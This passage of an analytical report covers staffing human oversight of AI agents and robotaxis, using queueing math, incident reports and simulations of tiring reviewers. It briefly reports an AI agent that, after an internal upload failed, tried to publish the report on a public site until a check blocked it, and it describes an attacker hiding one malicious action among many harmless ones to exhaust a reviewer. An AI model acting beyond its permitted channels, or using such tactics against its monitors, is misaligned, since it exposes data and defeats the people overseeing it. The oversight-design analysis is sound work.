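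Remote support gives mixed evidence for the claim that autonomy makes overseers less available. Waymo's assistants answer in seconds on average, even though each car needs them less often than it used to. A paid team that handles requests from many machines can therefore avoid the usual problem of an overseer who has turned to other things. But a surge in requests could still overwhelm the team, because sharing the work this way keeps most of its members busy and leaves few spare.

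Coding agents can produce a surge in the same way. If forty agents use one login service and it fails, all forty may escalate within minutes. At ten minutes each, one overseer would need six hours and 40 minutes to answer them separately. But requests with the same cause can often be given the same answer, and the overseer could tell all forty agents to wait until the service is back. Waymo's new ability to mark a blacked-out region does something similar for its cars. To respond this way, an agent's overseer needs a display that groups related requests and the authority to answer them together.

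### When more assistants would not help

Remote advice probably couldn't have fixed the causes of two large stoppages in 2026. In one, on 31 March, more than a hundred robotaxis belonging to Baidu, a Chinese technology company, stopped in Wuhan and trapped some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police suspected a system failure (Caixin Global, 2026).

Passengers also had trouble getting help. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a man stuck in the middle of a ring road, with trucks passing on both sides, whose calls from the car's screen kept disconnecting. Another passenger saw a message saying that staff should arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, according to The Republic. That estimate may have been realistic for a single breakdown. The reports don't establish whether Baidu had too few people to answer calls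 or whether the failure also affected the phone system.

The other stoppage was in San Francisco on the Fourth of July weekend. Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, ran out of battery and stopped in the road. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo staff and the fire department took several hours to get through and clear them. A remote assistant can't get a car with a dead battery to move, so the cars had to be cleared by the few people who could reach them. Once again, the number of cars to collect depended on how many were on the road.

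An estimate of surge capacity should therefore cover each kind of help separately. A company might have enough assistants to answer every question within a minute but only two recovery crews. With software agents, the shortage might be of people with the right access. Ten engineers could understand that a database needs restoring, but only one might have permission to restore it.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

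A remote assistant can also answer in time but be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of one such case in Austin, Texas. At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

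The car was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent an assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus during the stop. Nobody crashed.

The answer came while the car was still waiting, so only the second factor of availability failed. The car had already stopped in a safe and legal place, so receiving no answer would have been better than receiving this one.

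The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant answered "No". Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had provided outdated information, but neither explanation seems very likely. By Markey's account, the Waymo assistants without US licences work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The bus was also stopped with its signals on, so a delay of a fraction of a second should have made little difference.

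The case also shows that a car may not reject unsafe advice, even though Waymo and the other companies told Markey that the car makes the final decision. The car can reject bad advice when it has its own evidence, such as when an assistant suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist in it. Here the car was relying on the assistant to tell it whether the bus's signals were active. Once it accepted that they were not, it had no obvious reason to stay.

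An AI agent can have the same problem. If an agent asks whether another copy of the old records exists and the engineer wrongly says yes, a rule against deleting the only copy no longer protects the records. For a question like this, the agent should ask for evidence it can check, such as the copy's location, and then check it, even though a yes or no would be quicker.

One wrong answer doesn't show how often assistants make mistakes, since the total number of questions about school buses is unknown. Assistants' mistakes also may not explain the wider problem of Waymo cars passing school buses. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is examining whether an earlier software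 recall worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for having the corrected software fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Separating the two causes would require knowing whether the car asked for help in each incident and what the assistant replied. The NTSB has published this information for the January case and may do so for others. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

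## Setting the escalation rate and the staffing together

The rule that determines when an agent asks for help also determines how much work reaches its overseers. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for building oversight rules into an agent's software, therefore holds that a designer has to choose the rule and the number of people who will answer together. Queueing theory gives a good estimate of how long requests will wait for a team of a given size. The designer has to estimate separately whether those people will still be at their desks and paying attention when requests become rare.

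### Offered load and the Erlang C formula

Offered load is the amount of work that arrives, expressed as the number of people it would keep busy. It equals the requests per hour multiplied by the average handling time in hours. Handling time includes regaining context and deciding, but not the wait for someone to be free.

Suppose 200 agents together send 60 requests an hour, each taking four minutes to handle. The load is 60 × 4/60 = 4, which four people could keep up with only if they never paused. But requests arrive irregularly, so they would sometimes sit idle and could never make up the lost time. The queue would keep growing, so the team needs more than four people.

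The Erlang C formula gives the wait for a larger team. Agner Krarup Erlang worked it out for telephone lines in the early twentieth century, and call centres still use it to decide how many people to employ. With load a, c overseers and average handling time h, the chance that a request has to wait is

P(wait) = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X), where X = (a^c/c!) × c/(c − a)

and the average wait over all requests, including those that don't wait at all, is

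mean wait = P(wait) × h ÷ (c − a)

For a load of 4 and six overseers, X is 5.69 × 3 = 17.07 and the other terms add up to 42.87. The chance of waiting is 17.07 ÷ 59.93, or 28%. The mean wait is 0.285 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.57 minutes, or about 34 seconds.

*SARC* uses the same formula in different notation, but defines the arrival rate per agent. To apply it to a shared team, one must first multiply that rate by the number of agents. Otherwise the formula would count escalations from only one of the 200 agents, and a single overseer would appear almost idle.

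### Fewer requests, more idle time

Now suppose the agents improve enough to settle the easy questions themselves. They send only six requests an hour, but these are harder and take eight minutes each. The load falls to 6 × 8/60 = 0.8.

| Requests | Overseers | Time busy | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 an hour, 4 min each | 5 | 80% | 2 min 13 s | 16% |
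| 60 an hour, 4 min each | 6 | 67% | 34 s | 2% |
| 6 an hour, 8 min each | 1 | 80% | 32 min | 71% |
| 6 an hour, 8 min each | 2 | 40% | 1 min 31 s | 11% |
| 6 an hour, 8 min each | 3 | 27% | 11 s | 1% |

Although the work has fallen by 80%, requests to a single overseer would wait 32 minutes on average instead of about two, even though that overseer would be no busier than each member of the old team of five. Adding a second overseer cuts the wait to about a minute and a half but leaves both idle for 36 minutes of every hour, compared with 20 minutes for the six overseers before.

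When requests are rare, each overseer therefore has to be idle for more of the time. If overseers are paid $60 an hour, each answer costs $6 with the team of six and $20 with the team of two. The total cost still falls, from $360 an hour to $120. But a manager who sees two people idle for most of the day will be tempted to remove one of them or give both other work.

The extra idle time comes from the smaller team. Six people are rarely all busy at once, but a lone overseer who is helping one agent is unavailable to all the others. A company with 2,000 of the improved agents, sending 60 eight-minute requests an hour, could avoid most of the idle time by having all the agents share one group of overseers. Ten people would be busy 80% of the time, and requests would wait about 98 seconds. Ten separate teams of two would need twice as many people for nearly the same wait. The saving is smaller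 if each of the ten knows less about the jobs and takes longer to regain context.

Many answers can also be late even when the average wait is short. In *SARC*'s main example, a person must approve any purchase order of €50,000 or more within ten minutes. If the two overseers in the table had this deadline, 36% of their answers would be late once handling time is included, even though their mean wait is a minute and a half. The old team of six would have been late on 10%.

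More people would barely help, because some requests take longer than ten minutes to handle even when someone picks them up immediately. With unlimited overseers, 29% of answers would still be late. Halving the handling time to four minutes would cut that share to 9% with the same two people. A designer who compares only the wait in the queue with the deadline could miss this and hire more people instead of making the requests easier to answer.

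### Where the formula is too optimistic

Erlang C assumes that requests are independent and equally likely to arrive at any moment. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones increasingly rare. Finally, it assumes that every request waits until an overseer is free, that any overseer can answer it, and that overseers never leave.

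In practice, agents send more requests at some times of day than at others. If they sent 12 requests an hour in the morning instead of six, two overseers would be busy 80% of the time and the mean wait would rise from a minute and a half to 14 minutes. A daily average wouldn't show this, so the team should calculate the load for each hour.

Handling times may also vary more than the formula allows. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general result for a queue served by one person or by one team acting together:

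mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × average handling time

Here ρ is the share of time the server is busy, and v measures how much handling times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). Exponential times have v = 1, which gives the same 32-minute mean wait as before for a lone overseer. If nine requests in ten take four minutes and the tenth takes 44, the average is still eight minutes, but v is 2.25 and the mean wait rises to 52 minutes. If every request took exactly eight minutes, the mean wait would be 16 minutes.

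Agents could easily produce this pattern, since most of their requests might need only a quick look while a few require the overseer to reconstruct a day's work. Making those few easier to review can shorten the queue more than saving the same total time on the quick ones.

Bartolucci and Vivo wrote their model for people who review AI drafts, some of which contain errors that come back later as extra work. A hurried answer to an agent can also create extra work. If one answer in five is wrong and returns as another eight-minute request, the load on the lone overseer rises from 0.8 to 1.0, and the queue never stops growing. In their model, a long queue also gives reviewers a reason to hurry, because time spent checking one draft delays all the others. A reviewer who minimises total losses therefore checks fewer drafts, and checks them less thoroughly. For the same reason, an overseer may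 approve requests less carefully in a busy hour, even without being tired.

The assumption that requests are independent may be the least realistic. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots. It cites a comparison of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agents that share a blind spot probably also get stuck on the same things, and so ask for help at the same time.

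A designer should plan for bad periods as well as average ones. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested a rule that sends some transactions to human reviewers. Reviewers had to check an average of 46% of events on one dataset, ULB, and 43% on another, Elliptic++. A team able to review half of all events would still have had too much work in 41% of the periods on ULB and 11% of those on Elliptic++. These figures don't show how long any event would have waited for review.

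### When all the agents ask at once

If a service that all 200 agents depend on fails, and each agent sends one request that takes an overseer eight minutes, the requests add up to nearly 27 hours of work. Six overseers would clear them in about 4.4 hours, and two would take about 13.3 hours.

As with the driverless cars, the surge has stayed the same size while the team has shrunk. If each request has a three-hour deadline, six overseers can answer 135 of the 200 in time, and two can answer only 45. Meeting every deadline would take nine overseers.

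Few companies would pay nine people to handle a load of 0.8. A company could keep two on duty and seven others on call, if those seven know the work and can start within minutes. It could also limit how many agents depend on the same service. A tool for answering related requests together would help if the company builds it before the surge, whereas Waymo added its equivalent only after the San Francisco blackout.

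### When availability depends on the rate

If the 200 agents improved again and together sent only 0.6 requests an hour, still at eight minutes each, Erlang C would give a mean wait of 42 seconds with one overseer. That figure is correct only if the overseer stays at the desk for the other 55 minutes of every hour. At such a low rate, the wait depends mainly on whether the overseer is there, since requests rarely queue behind one another.

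A simple model can include this. Let N be the number of situations that really need a person, s the share of them that the agents escalate, and A, as before, the probability that an escalation gets a sound answer in time. The number that nobody resolves is

unresolved = N × (1 − s × A)

Suppose that 1,000 hours of agent work contain 20 such situations and that the agents escalate 90% of them. They also send other requests that don't really need a person. The values of A below are invented:

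| Requests the overseer gets | A | Unresolved situations |
|---|---|---|
| Too many, so the overseer approves them without much thought | 0.5 | 11 |
| A moderate number | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Too few, so the overseer has left or lost track | 0.4 | 12.8 |

With these inputs, cutting needless requests helps at first and then does harm. Keeping s at 90% is optimistic, however, because a rule that removes needless requests will usually remove some necessary ones too. If the moderate setting caught only 70% of the situations, 8.8 would go unresolved, still fewer than the 11 at the busiest setting. The moderate setting would lose this advantage only if s fell below about 56%.

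The result is very different if requests become rare because the agents got better. Suppose the agents now meet only two situations in 1,000 hours that need a person. Even with the overseer half as available as before (A = 0.4), only 1.3 go unresolved, compared with 5.6 under the moderate setting.

This conclusion can reverse if the remaining situations are more severe. If each unresolved situation used to cost $40, the moderate setting lost $224 per 1,000 hours. If the two that remain are the hardest and cost $200 each when unresolved, the better agents lose $256 over the same period. The losses are equal when the remaining situations cost a little over four times the original amount. A designer should therefore estimate the cost of the remaining situations before treating a fall in their number as an improvement.

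Until someone publishes measured values of A at different escalation rates, a team can estimate them roughly by comparing busy and quiet weeks in its own log.

### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates the part of this curve where there are too many requests, using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan chose many to be ambiguous or deliberately disguised, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the ambiguous ones, both on a risk scale from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and a simulated reviewer sees the rest.

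The reviewer's reliability depends on n, the number of actions reviewed so far:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review. It is 60% after 45 reviews and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65.

Turan then varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the reviewer never saw them or because the reviewer was too tired to catch them:

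| Capacity C | Best share to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

So escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds. Turan says this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire and is not a finding about real people. If reviewers become less reliable fast enough with each review, some amount of reviewing must be too much. The simulation is useful for showing how the best share to escalate changes with review capacity, and for checking that the effect can appear with risk scores from a working system.

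The 64% is not a target for a real deployment, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous and a good rule would escalate about that share even if the reviewer never tired. In ordinary use, most of a coding agent's actions are harmless, so the best share to escalate would probably be far lower.

The fresh reviewer is also unrealistically good. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's trial caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and treats the absolute figures as lower bounds on the danger that gets through.

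More importantly for rare requests, the simulated reviewer is always present. Their reliability also depends on the number of reviews but not on how quickly they arrive, so 125 requests in an hour tire the reviewer as much as 125 in a month. A simulated reviewer who receives a single request is at their best, whereas the weak form of the claim about autonomy predicts that a real one may be asleep or have forgotten the job. If the simulation also made the reviewer less available at low escalation rates, the best share to escalate would stay the same or rise, because each additional request would help keep the reviewer available.

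Turan used the same model to study an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. A cautious rule that escalates 88% of routine actions tires the reviewer quickly, and after 50 harmless actions the malicious one gets through 40% of the time. Under a rule that escalates 26% of routine actions, the reviewer stays reliable until about 100 harmless actions have been sent. The attacker can still succeed by sending more, so escalating less only delays the problem. A limit on how many requests one job may send would address it more directly.

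Reviewers may also disagree about the right answer. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately (a score of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers may agree more or less than this. Still, before a team measures how often its overseers are right, it should have two of them judge the same requests separately, because some apparent errors may be disagreements about how much risk is acceptable.

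### Deferring to experts with limited capacity

Machine learning researchers study a similar choice, called "learning to defer", in which a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a human expert. Early work applied a fixed penalty for each question passed to the expert. That makes sense if experts are always available, but the penalty should be larger when they are busy, because each new question delays the ones behind it.

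*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes that delay in its model. The system should refer a question to the expert if the expected cost of its own error exceeds the cost of the expert's time plus the cost of the extra congestion. Suppose an error costs $200 and eight minutes of an overseer's time cost $8. When nobody is waiting, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 96% likely to be right. If a backlog means that asking also adds $15 in delays to other work, it should ask only when it is less than 88.5% likely to be right. An agent that is 90% likely to be right should therefore ask when there is no backlog but decide for itself when there is one.

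Saketos and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions to test a method that learns such a rule while it runs. Taking the queue into account made no difference when the expert answered each question before the next arrived, but it was essential to keeping costs low when the expert was slower and questions piled up. This suggests that a team whose agents rarely ask gains little from a threshold that changes with the queue, except during a surge.

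Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, also let the AI become less reliable for a time, for example because its inputs have changed. Their best rule escalates less as the queue grows, but escalates more when the AI is performing badly. The second result depends on the extra risk of error outweighing the extra congestion. They simulated content moderation with five human reviewers and more cases than those reviewers could handle:

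| Rule for escalating | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.4 | 0.2 | 40.9% |
| Adjusts to the queue | 27.0 | 5.8 | 4.7% |
| Adjusts to the queue and to the AI's reliability | 26.1 | 6.1 | 2.5% |

Nearly all the saving came from adjusting to the queue. Under the fixed threshold, the queue was almost empty on average, although Wang and Rachev say the threshold failed partly because it built up massive queues. It seems to have failed mainly because it left reviewers idle while the AI made mistakes they could have caught, so a short queue is poor evidence that a threshold is well chosen.

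Applying such a rule to every decision would be dangerous, because during a surge the agents would ask less often just when something unusual was happening. Wang and Rachev therefore set a maximum risk above which the AI may never act alone, however long the queue. If those compulsory cases alone exceed what the team can handle, no threshold for the remaining cases can fix the problem. For example, ten compulsory requests an hour at eight minutes each make a load of 1.33, so one overseer will fall behind even if the agents never ask about anything else. The team then has to hire someone or give the agents less work.

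None of these models accounts for whether the overseer can respond well when the agent escalates, which is an important gap. Saketos and colleagues assume the experts are always right, and Wang and Rachev assume human quality is perfect and constant. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) models availability as a long-run limit on how much work each person or model can take, so an overseer could be well within the limit but asleep when an escalation arrives at 2 a.m.

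*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to modelling a person who can have too little to do. Its simulated expert improves over the first few cases and then tires. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% and eventually falls towards 70%. The method also sets a minimum and a maximum for the expert's workload, but the minimum is meant to control how the work is shared, not to keep the expert in practice. The expert starts afresh in each session, so the simulation can't show what happens after a month without a case.

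Overseers with a fixed amount of attention can catch more problems if they are sent the right cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which escalating selected cases to people detected about 15% more of the real problems than overseeing everything, at the same low rate of false alarms. The gain may not hold at other false-alarm rates, but it suggests that a team whose overseers are skimming should consider sending them fewer, better-chosen requests before hiring more people.

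### Limits in on-call work

Software companies already pay engineers to be ready for rare and urgent problems. Google's *Being On-Call* describes rules for its site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running. An engineer on call must be able to start work within about five minutes for the most urgent services and about 30 minutes for others.

Google allows at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause and writing a report afterwards. The median should be zero, to leave time for shifts that have more. If incidents arrive at random, a median of zero means an average of less than 0.7 per shift, or about four hours of work. The engineer is then busy at most about 35% of the time, close to the 40% for the two overseers in the example.

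The limit of two doesn't carry over to requests from agents. The two overseers would together receive about 72 requests in 12 hours, but these would take less than ten hours in total. For agents, it would be more useful to limit the hours of work per shift than the number of requests. Google also counts alerts with the same cause as one incident and tries to send only one alert per incident, which would suit requests from agents too.

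Being on call also takes up only part of an engineer's time, at most 25% at Google. With two people on call at a time in week-long shifts, a team at a single site needs at least eight engineers, each on call one week a month. Google prefers to divide larger teams between distant sites, with at least six people at each, so nobody has to work at night. An on-call rotation costs less than keeping two people at a desk around the clock, which would take more than eight people on 40-hour weeks and leave them no time for other work. The rotation works only if the deadline leaves time for someone to stop what they are doing and open a laptop.

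Google's *Identifying and Recovering from Overload* warns that an overloaded team is more likely to make errors, and that the point at which this happens varies by team. *Being On-Call* warns of the opposite problem, which it calls "operational underload." Engineers who are out of touch with a system for long periods become overconfident or underconfident, and discover what they don't know only when something breaks. Google therefore keeps teams small enough for every engineer to be on call at least once or twice a quarter, and also runs drills.

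This advice comes from one company's experience. Google bases the limit of two incidents on the average length of an incident, but gives no measurements to support the 25% cap or the minimum of one or two turns on call a quarter. The advice is still some of the most relevant evidence for overseers of agents, because these engineers answer rare requests about complicated software and do other work in between. It supports the weak form of the claim on lost skill. It also suggests that people can stay available for rare requests if their employer pays them to and keeps the rota small.

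### Working out the numbers

A designer can combine these pieces in the following order, and should expect to go round more than once.

1. **Deadline.** For each kind of request, decide how long an answer remains useful and what share of answers must arrive by then. Suppose the 200 improved agents need 95% of answers within 30 minutes.
2. **Load.** Multiply the requests per hour by the handling time, separately for each part of the day. Use handling times from careful answers. The agents' load is 0.8 if the rate is steady.
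3. **Surge.** Find the largest group of agents that could ask at once for the same reason, and calculate how many people could answer them all before harm is done. For all 200 agents and a limit of three hours, this is nine.
4. **Staffing.** Choose the smallest team that meets the target on ordinary days. One overseer would answer only 53% of requests within 30 minutes, and two would answer 96%. Then decide who else can join in a surge. If the two overseers are likely to be away for part of their shift, the 96% is too high, and the designer should multiply it by the chance that someone is there.
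5. **Threshold.** Reserve time for the requests that must always reach a person. Add other kinds of request in order of how much expected loss an answer prevents, and stop when the next kind isn't worth the overseer's time or would make the queue too long.
6. **Recheck.** Repeat the calculation whenever the agents, their tasks or their number change. A new model may halve the rate and double the handling time in a week.

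The threshold needs another check, because a team learns whether an agent was right mainly when someone reviews its decision. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system that becomes overconfident about one kind of question stops escalating it, and so never receives the corrections that would show its mistake. The team should have someone review a small random sample of the decisions that agents made alone. These reviews can be done in quiet hours, when they also give an idle overseer a reason to look at the agents' work.

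Several patterns in the log suggest that the rate and the staffing no longer fit each other:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The oldest unanswered request gets older each day | The load is near or above the number of overseers | Remove needless requests or add people |
| Answers get faster as the queue grows, and refusals become rare | Overseers are skimming | Send fewer requests and check a sample of approvals |
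| Notice time grows as requests become rarer | Overseers have left or taken on other work | Set up a paid rota or share overseers between more agents |
| Handling time grows as requests become rarer | The remaining requests are harder, or overseers have lost track | Recalculate the load and put more context in each request |
| Reviews find serious mistakes that no agent escalated | The agents ask too rarely about that kind of decision | Lower the threshold for that kind |

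Faster answers can also be a good sign, since the agents may have started to explain their requests better. To check, the team can track what share of the requests that deserve refusal overseers catch. If that share hasn't fallen, overseers are saving time without letting more bad requests through. But a system that rarely escalates will produce few such requests. At one a month, the team would need most of a year to notice that the share had dropped from nine in ten to half.

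## Deciding what the agent does while nobody answers

Even a well-staffed team misses some requests. If two overseers get six requests an hour and answer 96% of them within the half-hour limit, they miss about six a day. The designer should therefore decide beforehand what the agent will do when nobody answers. Otherwise the agent may improvise. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automatic check blocked it.

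### Does harm grow while the agent waits?

Stopping can cause harm even when it seems cautious. The stalled cars in San Francisco blocked an ambulance. With software, the effect of stopping can change within a single job. The agent moving the shop's order records can stop safely at 2 a.m., because the shop still runs on the old database. But if it stops at 5.30, halfway through the final switch, the shop may be unable to open at six.

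An agent can wait for an answer as long as harm doesn't grow in the meantime. If harm does grow, the agent needs a better option than waiting, and asking for help doesn't count as one. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026), which evaluates how agents cope as difficulties accumulate, applies this rule when it classifies their responses. In one run, an agent registering patients in an emergency department proposed to take a patient's name verbally and hold the registration data locally. That counted as a fallback because registration continued in a reduced form, while apologising to the patient for the wait did not count.

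That classification measures whether the work continues, so a safe stop gets no credit, even though it is still the right response for the old records. The designer should mark the parts of a job where stopping does harm, and have the agent settle any open questions before starting any of those parts.

### Six possible responses

**Waiting** suits a question that someone will probably answer soon, when the delay does little harm. The agent sits idle, though, and the request may get lost. In reply to a user's bug report, *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, Cursor's staff confirmed that a pending question lost its link to the agent if the connection dropped because it had been idle too long. Waiting can also use up a job's time limit. ConnectOnion, a small vendor, now stops the clock while a person reviews a request, because the job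 could otherwise have no time left for the next safe step.

**The agent can refuse the action and carry on with other work**, which suits jobs with independent parts. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes that the system save the action with all its details and send the request while the agent works on something else. If the answer is yes, the action resumes exactly where it stopped. The agent may have to redo some of its other work if the answer affects it. The saved action may also be out of date. If the engineer approves deleting 3,000 records and there are 3,100 by morning, the agent should ask again.

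**Stopping in a safe state** is best when all the remaining work depends on the answer, or when the agent seems to have misunderstood the job. It delays the job, and a state that is safe for an hour may not be safe overnight, for example if the agent has locked a database table that the shop needs. A job can also stop safely every night and never finish, so the team should count how often each job stops this way.

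**Taking the most reversible option** makes sense when delay is harmful and mistakes are easy to undo. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) sorts actions by whether the system can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for those it can't reverse. Sending an email falls in that last group. When this approach fails, it is usually because the chance to undo the action expires before anyone looks. For example, a deleted file that stays in a recycle bin for 30 days is recoverable only if someone notices in that time.

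Suppose an agent has to choose between two layouts for a report. It has a 30% chance of choosing wrongly, redoing the work would cost $20, and waiting costs $4 an hour. Choosing now has an expected cost of $6, the same as waiting an hour and a half. The agent should therefore wait at 11 a.m., when answers usually take 20 minutes, but choose at 2 a.m., when no answer is likely before nine. If a wrong choice would do $5,000 of permanent damage, the expected cost rises to $1,500, and the agent should wait for as long as it takes.

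**Passing the request to a second person** suits urgent questions that need judgement, provided that person has the authority to decide. They have to learn the context from scratch, so the agent must pass the request on early. If the colleague on night duty usually needs 80 minutes to answer, a request with a 5 a.m. deadline has to reach them by 3.40.

The request can also go unanswered because two people each think the other has it. In the shift handoff that *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes, tasks move only once the receiving person accepts them. *SCOPE* (2026) sets a useful minimum for customer service, where a live transfer, a ticket for a specialist or a promise of contact counts as escalation but giving the customer a phone number doesn't.

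**The agent can pass the request to an automatic reviewer.** This works for questions about whether an action is safe or permitted, and the reviewer can be far more accurate than a tired person. It can't determine whether the accounts department still needs the old records unless that is written down somewhere. It also uses extra computing, gets some verdicts wrong, and leaves a few requests for people, which still need a fallback in case nobody answers. In an illustrative snapshot OpenAI gives of its own use, a reviewer checked 720 actions and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

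### A decision table

A fallback needs a time at which it starts. Tallam's scheme gives some interruptions a time limit, but an escalated action resumes only when somebody responds, so an unanswered request could wait forever. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) closes this gap by giving each request a deadline, after which the system follows a safe default set by policy. The table suggests what that default might be:

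| The action | Someone will probably answer in time | Probably nobody will |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | Wait if that is cheap; otherwise act and report | Act, and report while there is still time to undo it |
| Can be partly undone | Hold it and do other work | Do the part that can be undone and pass the rest to a second person |
| Can't be undone, and waiting is harmless | Hold it and do other work | Stop in a safe state and ask again in working hours |
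| Can't be undone, and waiting does harm | Ask two people at once | Ask a second person and take a step, approved in advance, that limits the harm |

If no acceptable step exists for the bottom right-hand cell, the agent shouldn't do that work when nobody is on duty.

*CHAP* has a customer-service example to compare with the old records. A customer has two open orders but mentions cancelling only one. The agent is unsure about the other, so it asks a colleague a question with fixed options and a default that applies if nobody answers in time. The times, cost and default below are invented.

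| | Old order records | Customer with two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May the agent delete 3,000 records that don't fit the new format? | Does the customer want to keep the second order? |
| Deadline | 5 a.m., when the switch must start | 4 p.m., when the parcels leave |
| Can the agent undo it? | No, because there is no other copy | It can release a held order, but not recall a parcel |
| Does harm grow while it waits? | No, the shop runs on the old database | Yes, after 4 p.m. an unwanted parcel costs $12 to return |
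| Fallback | Keep the records, postpone the switch and ask in the morning | Cancel the order the customer named, hold the other for a day and tell the customer |

Holding the second order will annoy a customer who wanted it quickly. If the customer is still in the chat, the agent should ask them.

The agent could try to make the deletion reversible by copying the old records somewhere else first. That would be sensible if it has permission to store customer data there, but it doesn't justify making the switch, because once the shop has taken a morning's orders on the new database, going back means moving those orders too.

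### Turning urgent questions into scheduled ones

Many questions become urgent only because the agent asks them late. The agent could have compared all the records with the new format at 7 p.m., before moving any of them. If the check took 20 minutes, the engineer could have dealt with the 3,000 records that didn't fit before going home.

Asking before work starts has another advantage, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual permission requests. Anthropic's *User input* notes that Claude's clarifying questions are especially common in plan mode, where Claude studies the files and proposes a plan before changing anything. But a plan can't anticipate everything, and an agent that asks about every remote possibility will tire its overseer before the job begins.

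The agent can save questions that come up later for the overseer's working hours, if the work doesn't immediately depend on them. It should start with the question that holds up the most work and keep the list short. Claude's question tool allows at most four questions at a time, with two to four options each. A Cursor user complained in *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions* of getting up to ten at once, some of which took real investigation. The time limit expired before the user had finished, the agent went on without the answers, and the user lost what they had written.

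Overnight, the agent can do everything up to the first irreversible step and leave that step for the morning. It could copy the records that fit, test the new database and write the deletion script without running it. The engineer should enforce this limit with a rule in the settings that denies the action, because an instruction in the conversation can be lost. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that the automatic check in Claude Code will respect an instruction such as "wait until I review before deploying", but that it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time and may lose it when the software condenses a long conversation to save space.

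Moving requests from night to day can prevent many failures. Suppose an agent sends ten requests a month at night, when availability is 0.42. On average, 5.8 of them fail. If it can send seven of them during the day instead, when availability is 0.8, the average falls to 3.1.

### What a request should contain

Someone who has just woken up, or has never seen the job, should be able to answer from the request itself. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that contact people, includes the reason for the request, what has happened so far and what the person needs to do. An overseer also needs to know how long they have and what will happen if they don't answer. For the old records, the request might look like this:

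| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to delete 3,000 order records that don't fit the new format |
| Options | Delete them permanently; extend the new format, about two hours' work; or keep the old database for these records |
| Deadline | 5 a.m. for tonight's switch |
| If nobody answers | The shop stays on the old database for another day, and no data is lost |
| State of the work | All other records copied and tested. No other copy of these found in the backups (list of places searched attached). Not checked: whether any department uses them |
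| Urgency | Can wait until morning |

The request should describe the state of the work, separating what the agent has checked from what it has assumed, and include evidence the overseer can open. In this case, the line about departments matters most because it reminds a sleepy engineer to think of accounts. The request should also mention any rule that made the agent stop. *CHAP* includes such rules in a shift handoff, along with the current status, the next action and anything blocking it.

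The agent should treat the person's answer as covering only what the request described. If an engineer approves extending the format, the agent doesn't have approval to delete whatever still doesn't fit afterwards.

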